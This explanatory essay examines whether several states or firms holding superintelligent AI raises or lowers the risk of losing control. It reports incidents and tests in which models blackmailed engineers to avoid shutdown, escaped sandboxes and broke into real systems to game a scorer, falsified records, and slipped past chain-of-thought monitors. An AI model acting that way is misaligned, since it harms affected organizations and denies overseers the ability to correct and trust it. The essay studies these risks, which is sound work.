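# Loss of control when several states or firms hold superintelligent AI

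## What do Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim about superintelligences held by rivals?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Nobody has built one. Two of the best-known writers on the subject are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Both argue that a superintelligence would endanger everybody even if the people who built it meant no harm, because they could lose control of it. People usually discuss this danger as if there were only one superintelligence. But several companies, in at least two rival countries, are working toward more capable AI, and it is not obvious whether the danger would increase, decrease or just change if more than one of them built a superintelligence.

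In December 2026, the leading AI developers are companies, not governments. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind. These systems beat experts at some work, including parts of research mathematics, but still fail at tasks that a competent engineer could do, so none of them is a superintelligence. Companies may not stay in charge of this work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) expected governments to nationalize any project on their territory that looked close to a breakthrough, and thought that a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign project. "Holder" therefore means any state or firm that built or operates a superintelligence, whether or not it controls it.

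### The vocabulary

*Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, but they do not qualify because they can only play chess. A superintelligence would also plan better than generals, argue better than diplomats and write better software than the engineers who secure the computers it runs on.

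An AI system is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended, and misaligned if it has others. An AI can be misaligned without feeling anything like hatred. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI instructed to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

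Loss of control means that no human can reliably correct, stop or redirect an AI system that shapes important outcomes. Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid and begins cutting off towns to power its own data centers. Humans have lost control if the minister orders a shutdown and the system keeps running from copies that nobody can find. If the shutdown had worked, the system would have been misaligned but still under human control.

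Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for its owner to "achieve complete world domination". His nearest historical example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favored threatening or launching a first strike to preserve this monopoly. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put an international agency in charge of uranium mining and nuclear technology, and Stalin rejected it. An owner can thus have something like a decisive advantage and let it lapse. Bostrom doubts that a superintelligent agent would be so restrained. Human leaders hesitate because they already have enough to lose, because conspirators may turn on one another, and because conquest is deadly and expensive. An AI system acting as a single agent need not share the first two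 worries, and a big enough technological lead might let it conquer with few deaths and little expense.

If the owner uses its advantage, the result may be a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy. The term applies whether the arrangement is good or bad. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart.

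The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful agents persist and none can overrule the rest. For example, the United States and China might each run a superintelligence, with neither able to make the other give its system up. This causes a good deal of confusion because the powerful agents could be the two governments, with machines that obey them, or the two machines, after the governments have lost control. People who find a multipolar world reassuring tend to have governments in mind. Bostrom's phrase, "multiple competing superintelligent agencies", could mean either.

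### One winner or several

Bostrom argues that whether several superintelligences would ever coexist depends largely on the speed of the "takeoff", his word for the passage from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts, but if it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For comparison, he looked at six technologies over which the great powers raced, including the atomic bomb, the satellite launcher and the intercontinental missile. The nearest follower trailed the leader by one to sixty months, which is generally longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

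The gap in capability between two close rivals can widen during takeoff. Bostrom gives an example in which takeoff lasts one year and the leader begins six months ahead. After nine months, the leader's system reaches what he calls the crossover point, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it combined. Progress then speeds up, and the leader has strong superintelligence by month twelve, three months before the follower reaches the crossover point. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those three months to disable its competitors permanently.

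The economist Robin Hanson does not believe that a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Brundage quotes him as arguing that intelligence is a name for being good at many tasks by means of many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it." On this view, several projects would normally hold superintelligence at the same time. Bostrom's book says fairly little about such multipolar outcomes, but *Superintelligence 17*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, cautions that this probably does not reflect a wider consensus that a singleton is more likely. Since 2014, several companies have stayed within months of one another, which fits Hanson's view better than Bostrom's. However, this is weak evidence about what would happen after the crossover point, which is when Bostrom's model predicts that the gap would open.

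### Misuse, war and loss of control

A world with several superintelligences could go wrong through misuse or war. A government with an obedient system might use it to crush dissent at home and dictate terms abroad, or two such governments might fight each other with weapons that neither had before. Bostrom considered both dangers in 2005, when he listed arms races and the harm a single state or elite could do with a decisive technological lead among the problems that a good singleton would solve.

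Misuse and war between governments can both happen while every system does what its holder tells it to do. In a loss of control, a laboratory switches on a system that has the wrong goals and then finds that it cannot switch it off. This can happen even if the laboratory has decent intentions and careful staff.

A government that mainly fears misuse has a reason to hurry if it trusts itself, because it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first. If it mainly fears loss of control, it has no such reason, since a friendly country's system would be no safer and hurrying increases the risk.

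In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, accuse the founders of AI companies of thinking only about who would have artificial superintelligence (ASI). They write that many founders feared the wrong people might "have" ASI and talked of the need to win an arms race. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would have it, and that "the only winner of an AI arms race would be the ASI itself."

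The remark depends on a difference between a superintelligence and every earlier prize in an arms race. The country that built the first atomic bomb owned a weapon with no goals of its own. A superintelligence would have goals, and would be better at pursuing them than its owner is at pursuing anything. If those goals are not the owner's, power passes to the machine as soon as the owner wins the race, and the winning country is no better off than the one that came second. This assumes that the builder fails to control the superintelligence. A builder that kept control would have won the race in the ordinary sense, and the founders would have been right to worry about the wrong people. The remark also assumes a single ASI. If there were several, the winners would be several machines, and people would have to hope that they gained something from the machines' rivalry.

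### The claim in three premises

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky sets out the case about rivals as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. A builder acting in good faith may fail to control its superintelligence.
2. More builders do not remove that risk, and may raise it.
3. Rival superintelligences will not reliably protect humans from one another.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think developers acting in good faith could still lose control of a superintelligence. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the control problem "looks quite difficult" and that humanity will probably get only one chance at it, because an unfriendly system would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect failure by default, because developers grow AI systems through training instead of writing their goals by hand.

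The weaker half of the premise about numbers is the modest claim that a careful builder's success does not by itself repair a careless builder's failure. The stronger half, that extra builders add danger, needs further support, such as evidence that competition leads them to skimp on safety. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think competition has this effect, and each uses the phrase "race to the bottom" or something close to it.

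Having several holders might help with premise 3 if one superintelligence stopped another from harming people, as states restrain other states and firms restrain other firms. This could fail in two ways. One system might get ahead and end the balance, or the systems might have more to gain from each other than from us. Yudkowsky made the second argument in 2022. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that AIs smart enough to matter would "likely collude".

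The premises are deliberately worded weakly, with "may" and "not reliably", so they support only the conclusion that a multipolar world offers no assurance against loss of control. To establish that humanity would die, one must also show that builders will fail, not just that they may, and that a system beyond human control would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares assert both claims, but Bostrom does not present either as certain.

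### Where Bostrom and Yudkowsky part

Bostrom thinks a multipolar outcome could come about by accident or by design, since some people might want several superintelligences so that each would face others of its own strength. His 2005 essay makes the general case against putting everything under one authority, or singleton. When a single state ruins its economy, competitors overtake it, its people can leave, and better-run neighbors serve as a model for reform. Under a bad singleton none of that happens, and "all the eggs are in one basket."

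Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes is nevertheless gloomy. He writes that the resulting competitive society is "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting". Machine workers that cost little to copy could push wages below what a person needs to live on. People who own capital might grow very rich if property rights held, but uncontrolled machines might also find ways to take that property. He did not expect the arrangement to be permanent, and in 2005 he thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

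For Yudkowsky and Soares, the number of holders hardly matters. Their central claim is that if any company or group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. On this view, five holders would mean five ways to reach the same outcome. They insist that the claim is conditional. They do not say that safe superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they think governments can still prevent an unsafe one by stopping further development.

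The distance between the two positions has grown. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers Yudkowsky and Soares directly: one could equally maintain, he writes, that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since disease and aging will kill everyone now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his simplest model people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they have about 1,400, the figure one gets by supposing that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, then building it raises life expectancy whenever

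(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is to say whenever x is below about 97 percent. Other versions of the model let safety research reduce the risk over time, and those often favor waiting, though usually for less than ten years.

Yudkowsky and Soares put x very close to one, and at that value Bostrom's own inequality implies that superintelligence should not be built, so the formula refutes their position less than it seems to. Bostrom disagrees with them mainly about how likely control is to fail. They may also disagree about whose lives to count, because Bostrom's model includes only people who already exist and gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. In a forum note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out the perspective of minimizing existential risk and that the paper does not settle which timeline would be best all things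 considered.

Bostrom is wary of an international agreement to pause because of rivalry between the parties. He warns that such an agreement could tempt each party to cheat, push the work into covert programs, or start a conflict when one country accuses another of breaking the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to attempt an agreement anyway. They expect that if a country cheats and succeeds in building superintelligence, its people will die along with everyone else.

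## Why would a state or firm lose control of a system it built in good faith?

A government or company with good intentions could lose control of a superintelligence if the system ended up with the wrong goals and nobody noticed until it was too powerful to correct. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that training does not settle which one it gets. They argue that most goals would give it reasons to gain power, resist shutdown, and hide these aims while it was weak. None of the steps in this argument involves a rival state or firm. Any of these steps could be wrong, and since 2025, AI systems that work for many hours without a person directing them have provided some evidence about them.

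### Intelligence does not fix goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals an agent has. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program, the program will try to lose as skillfully as it used to try to win. Yudkowsky makes the point in a list of reasons for pessimism on the website of his institute, MIRI, where he concludes that AIs "are not automatically nice."

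The thesis would be false if enough intelligence always brought good values. Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts and that anybody who fully understood them would want to act on them. If they are right about both, a superintelligence might become good just by thinking. But the second belief is hard to reconcile with con artists, who often understand very well that what they do is wrong. A machine could likewise study human morality only to predict how people will react.

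Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it does not establish how likely a bad goal is. It equally allows for a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to obey its operators. A builder who could choose the goal would have little to fear from orthogonality.

### Training selects behavior

Developers cannot simply choose the goal of a large language model. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and nobody can read the finished numbers and say what behavior they encode (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book). The score depends on what the model does, and different goals can lead it to do the same thing. Suppose a company trains a system to answer complaints and rewards it whenever customers give it a high rating. Its goal might become either helping customers or getting high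 ratings. The company would see almost no difference until the system got a chance to enter the ratings itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind trained to succeed "is being trained to want." They use "want" to describe behavior rather than feelings, in the sense that the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win because it sets traps and defends its queen. Their main analogy is evolution, which favored ancestors who survived and reproduced but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas a company can stop training, run tests and change what it rewards. This difference matters, but only if the tests can distinguish the intended goal from one that looks like it.

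An Anthropic experiment from November 2025, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, illustrates how unpredictable the effects of training can be. Researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained or told it to do. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behavior disappeared. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends on how it interprets the situation, and developers have some influence over that interpretation.

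The argument would fail if developers could reliably produce the goal they wanted, or could inspect a model and see which goal it had. It would be much weaker if trained systems turned out to have no stable goals, only a large collection of habits that varied with the situation.

### Why a system might seek power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to seek survival, resources and power. Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal: continued operation, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

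A system whose only goal is to find treatments for cancer would have a reason to stop its operators from shutting it down, because once shut down it would find no more treatments. It would have the same reason to stop them from retraining it to design bridges. It would also have a reason to acquire more computers, so that it could test more drugs, and more money to buy those computers. It would have these reasons even if it had no fear of death or desire for power. The same is true of a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which is Yudkowsky's usual example.

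However, a system can have a reason to gain power without having sufficient reason to take over. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between AI systems gaining power and humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to cause the second. A cancer-research system might gain a lot of power by persuading a government to buy it more computers, but the government would still be in charge.

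We can make the gap more precise with a simple model. Let C be how well the system's goal would fare if it kept cooperating with humans, T how well it would fare after a successful takeover, and F how well after a failed one. If p is the probability of success and T is greater than F, then an attempt makes sense only when

pT + (1 − p)F > C,

which means that p must be greater than (C − F)/(T − F). If C is 60, T is 100 and F is 0, the system should attempt a takeover only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of succeeding. Now suppose that its goal is just to finish today's accounts. Cooperation might then be worth 99, and it would need to be more than 99 percent sure. If it also cared strongly about not harming people, T could be lower than C and no probability would be high enough. So one can accept instrumental convergence and still expect many systems to cooperate.

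Yudkowsky would reply that a superintelligence could be almost certain of winning, so even a slight preference for taking over would be enough to make it try. The remaining disagreement is about whether training will produce systems with limited goals or ones that always have a use for more power. Companies have a reason to want the more ambitious kind, since customers will pay for agents that can carry out long projects on their own.

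### Good behavior while weak

The same inequality explains what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops when it is strong. A misaligned system with little chance of winning does best by cooperating, since developers would correct it if it showed its real goals. Its behavior would then look just like an aligned system's. As its abilities grow, p rises, and at some point cooperation stops being the better choice, even if its goals stay the same.

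This makes good behavior in tests hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory thinks its new system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned one would reveal its misalignment in one test out of ten. If the system passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 50 percent to about 26 percent. But if a misaligned system would never reveal its misalignment, the probability stays at 50 percent however many tests it passes.

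Yudkowsky describes a related problem that would exist even if the system deceived no one. Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to kill them, then hope that its good behavior carries over to conditions where it could kill them. Like Bostrom, he expects people to get only one attempt under dangerous conditions, which he calls the "first critical try". He writes on the MIRI list that people would work out how to align a superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would settle for a powerful system with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

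Kraus doesn't see why there should be such a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could overpower everybody. If ability rises gradually, some systems will presumably try to deceive people before they are good at it, and their developers will catch them and learn from it. Yudkowsky accepts that some problems will show up early, but he guesses that if deceiving the developers is a problem that appears at a typical time, about half of the others will appear after it. He doesn't base this on any measurement, but it is enough to show that catching early deception would not by itself make later systems safe.

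### Harm as a by-product

In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking compared humans facing a superintelligence to ants whose anthill is in an area that a hydroelectric project will flood. The engineer in charge does not hate ants. A superintelligence might similarly cover farmland with solar panels because it needs electricity, as one does in Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional takeover.

Engineers sometimes move a village or a rare animal before they flood a valley, because they care about it or because the law requires it. A superintelligence that cared about people even a little might leave them plenty of room, since it would have the resources of a whole planet and eventually of space. The anthill comparison also leaves out that humans will train the superintelligence, whereas ants had no influence over what engineers want. If training gives it some concern for people, the outcome could be quite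 different. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about that because of his view of training, and the anthill comparison adds no further evidence for his pessimism.

It also matters how powerful the system is, which Kraus points out is not the same as how intelligent it is. He notes that the fictional takeover succeeds partly because the laboratory ignores warning signs and has poor security. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make a takeover harder for a real system. But humans could also lose control without anyone dying, if a superintelligence kept everybody fed and comfortable but refused to let them change anything important.

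### Does it depend on rapid self-improvement?

Many people who doubt the danger think AI will improve more slowly than Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that the growth they expect is implausible. New ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures. For example, continuing to double the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The slowest step also tends to limit overall progress, so a system that thought a thousand times faster might still have to wait months for a factory or a clinical trial.

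Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that Thorstad's paper may be among the strongest cases against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems in quick succession. But they take the possibility seriously, and suggest that its early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. Thorstad's bottlenecks could still slow progress later, since writing code depends less on the physical world than most other parts of research.

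If Thorstad is right, the danger is smaller, but a system that took twenty years to surpass humans could still have the wrong goals. The extra time would help a great deal because developers could find mistakes in many generations of systems that were still too weak to defeat humans. That would undermine Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try much more than it would undermine orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

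### Do present systems accept correction?

A more direct objection is that companies already train AI systems to accept correction, and that this mostly works. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, asks them to be "broadly safe". *Claude’s new constitution* explains this as not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI.

Some good evidence supports this view. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's own summary of later work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test.

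A company could get a perfect score on an alignment test by training a model on the answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on cases close to the test improved the score but did not help in separate audits. They had more success with quite different material, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma and could achieve something reasonable by breaking rules or evading oversight. Learning to give good advice also improved how the model behaved when it faced a dilemma itself. This is hard to explain if training only teaches a model to imitate particular answers, and it is one of the better reasons to think that alignment can carry over to new situations. However, the model had no chance of overpowering anybody in the new situations tested.

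Training seems able to remove one kind of misbehavior quite thoroughly while others remain. Case studies that Anthropic published on its alignment blog in summer 2026 acknowledge the progress on blackmail, but they also describe problems that have turned up since, including agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person who was acting for someone else.

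AI systems might also help researchers align later systems, which Kraus considers perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any system clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones. They seem too sure, because a system could contribute useful ideas without being able to solve the whole problem, and researchers could test some of those ideas on weaker models first. But researchers could not safely test the ideas on a superintelligence, so they would still be relying on the results from weaker models carrying over to it.

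### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

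The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, and many of them had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 198 of the 898 tasks, none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer. It also reports that earlier training had reinforced complex cheating, which may have made the main model more inclined to cheat here. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, however, and gained nothing.

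This fits the argument about training quite well. OpenAI wanted models that solved problems, but its training partly rewarded success by any available means. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect information, credentials and access because these were generally useful, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Other agents produced by the same training saw what was happening and refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical".

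Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale, and in September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that nothing around it was real despite considerable evidence that it was. When researchers reran the episode from various points with clearer evidence, the model more readily admitted that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this behavior as "biased reasoning" and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

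Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehavior this serious. In one recreated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models always said first that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about using their lower rate to predict how they would behave in real situations.

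Anthropic published two further reports in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that these milder cases had minimal practical effects.

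Such incidents show that a company can mean well, employ many safety researchers and still fail to foresee or promptly stop what its systems do. That supports the premise that a well-meaning builder may lose control, and OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot". The incidents are much weaker evidence for a treacherous turn, in which a system secretly plans to take over. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents. The OpenAI agents did look for ways to falsify their own records, but mainly to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

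The companies also regained control, and ordinary precautions would have helped. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its monitors were not running on these tests, but they would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because a superintelligence would be better than its overseers at finding weaknesses in such precautions. If later models cause fewer incidents, they may be better aligned or better at avoiding detection.

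### Harder to oversee

Reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, can show that the model is behaving well only because it expects a test, which its behavior alone would not reveal. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned in December 2026 that this kind of oversight is becoming less reliable. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

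*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed problems that would take the same student about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when the researchers asked them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

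The institute also told models to try to escape a simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected version of the environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complicated steps.

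More intelligent models may well be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect this, although they describe their measures as imperfect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they found that as models get better at predicting text, which the first and largest stage of training teaches them to do, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down.

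## Does the danger grow with the number of states and firms building?

If one well-meaning company could lose control of a superintelligence, five such companies might seem five times as dangerous. That is roughly right under some assumptions and completely wrong under others. Suppose that each of n builders loses control with probability p, that their failures are independent, and that a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. People are then safe only if all n builders keep control, so the risk is

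1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each builder independently has a 10 percent chance of losing control, the risk that at least one does is 10 percent with one builder and about 41 percent with five. Each extra builder adds less risk than the one before, because another may already have lost control. The fifth still adds more than six percentage points, so a government that joins four other builders can't excuse itself by saying that the danger exists anyway.

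Now suppose that a catastrophe happens only if all n builders fail, perhaps because any superintelligence still under control could contain the rest. The risk is then p^n. With five builders that is one in 100,000, and people should want as many builders as possible.

Both calculations treat the failures as independent. If the builders would all succeed or all fail together, the risk is 10 percent on either assumption, however many there are. In reality, the failures are probably partly linked. In the middle row of this table, each builder has a 5 percent chance of failing because of a flaw that all five share, and enough chance of failing through its own mistake to bring its total to 10 percent.

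| Failures of five builders | Risk if one failure is enough | Risk if all five must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Partly due to a shared flaw | 28% | 5% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% |

This moderate correlation multiplies the risk in the right-hand column by 5,000. It weakens the hope that the systems that work will restrain the ones that don't, but it reduces the danger if one failure is enough. The dispute over the number of builders therefore depends on whether one failure is enough and how closely the failures are correlated.

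### Shared flaws

There are good reasons to expect the systems' failures to be highly correlated. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that developers now adapt most advanced language systems from a few foundation models (large general-purpose models), so nearly all of these systems may inherit the same defects. The leading companies train their own foundation models, but they use similar neural networks and much of the same public text. If this way of training tends to produce systems that are obedient only while they are weak, it will probably do so at every company.

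Copying makes the correlation stronger. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, and the new model may inherit faults that nobody has noticed in the original. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, gets an exact copy with the same goals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-equipped states. They doubt that any fix could raise a company to level four or five within a few months. An article on the legal site Lawfare adds that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they soon copy or reverse-engineer what the leader has learned.

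The number of holders can grow without any increase in the number of independent designs. Five states that run copies of one misaligned system get little protection from one another's systems, even if the states are bitter enemies. But a safety method that works on one copy should also work on the others, provided that somebody finds it in time and shares it.

Similar technology may also affect how builders behave. Choi and colleagues analyze two firms, each deciding whether to launch an AI product now or test it further. A firm gains most from a head start if its rival's product is also safe, since otherwise it would have no competitor. If the technologies are alike, the products are more likely to both be safe, so the head start is worth more and a premature launch is more tempting. But when the technologies are identical and testing is poor, the firms may both wait, each hoping that the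 other will launch first and reveal whether the product is safe. This result offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product.

### A race with one winner

So far we have assumed that p is the same however many builders there are. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect competition to raise it, because builders will take fewer precautions. The best-known model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If µ is large, capability matters a lot and a team gains relatively little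 by lowering s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

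When e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams that don't know anybody's capability, including their own, have no reason to cut safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. If both start with complete safety and one cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra one-point risk of disaster. That lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by half a point, which cancels the gain.

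With five teams, the same cut still adds half a point to a team's chance of winning. But the team would otherwise have won only one time in five, so the extra risk costs it just a fifth of a point. In general, teams keep cutting until

s = µ/(en),

which here is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. A team that will probably lose has little reason to be careful.

The model's most surprising result is that information makes things worse. Suppose that every team knows every team's capability. The leader must then be safe from a runner-up that abandons all precautions. If it is ahead by 0.3 and e = 1, it can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. When the gap is large the leader can be careful, but close races are very dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take risks to make up for their weakness. With µ = 2, the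 formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

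The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by accepting a slower pace, which Yudkowsky would deny. Teams choose once, know exactly how much risk they are taking, and can't negotiate or respond to one another. The race also ends with a single AI, so the model doesn't cover a world in which several builders succeed and each might lose control later. The model does show that p can rise with n even if all the builders would hate to cause a disaster.

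The result about information depends heavily on the teams' inability to respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

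Not seeing what rivals are doing therefore reduces the danger when nobody can react, but increases it when restraint depends on detecting cheating. Real laboratories can change their plans from month to month, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react is the more realistic of the two. However, their model also assumes that firms agree about how dangerous the technology is. A laboratory that thought the danger was small would have less reason to slow down, regardless of what its rival could see.

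### Do competitors take less care?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that speed should reduce safety, even in a laboratory that spends generously on safety. If a race makes AI development twice as fast, stronger models replace each generation in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it as an assistant. They will therefore have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Tests also lose much of their value in a race, because discovering that a system is dangerous helps little if the laboratory will not stop.

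Slowing down would give researchers more time with each model that comes before a dangerous system, so they would know more when it arrives. The usual answer to the objection, that safety research itself needs advanced models and so would be delayed too, is partly true but doesn't address this.

Additional builders can raise the risk even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose five laboratories honestly estimate the danger of a new system, and four decide it is too great. The fifth goes ahead because its estimate of the danger is the lowest, and therefore the most likely to be too low. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse" and note that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone.

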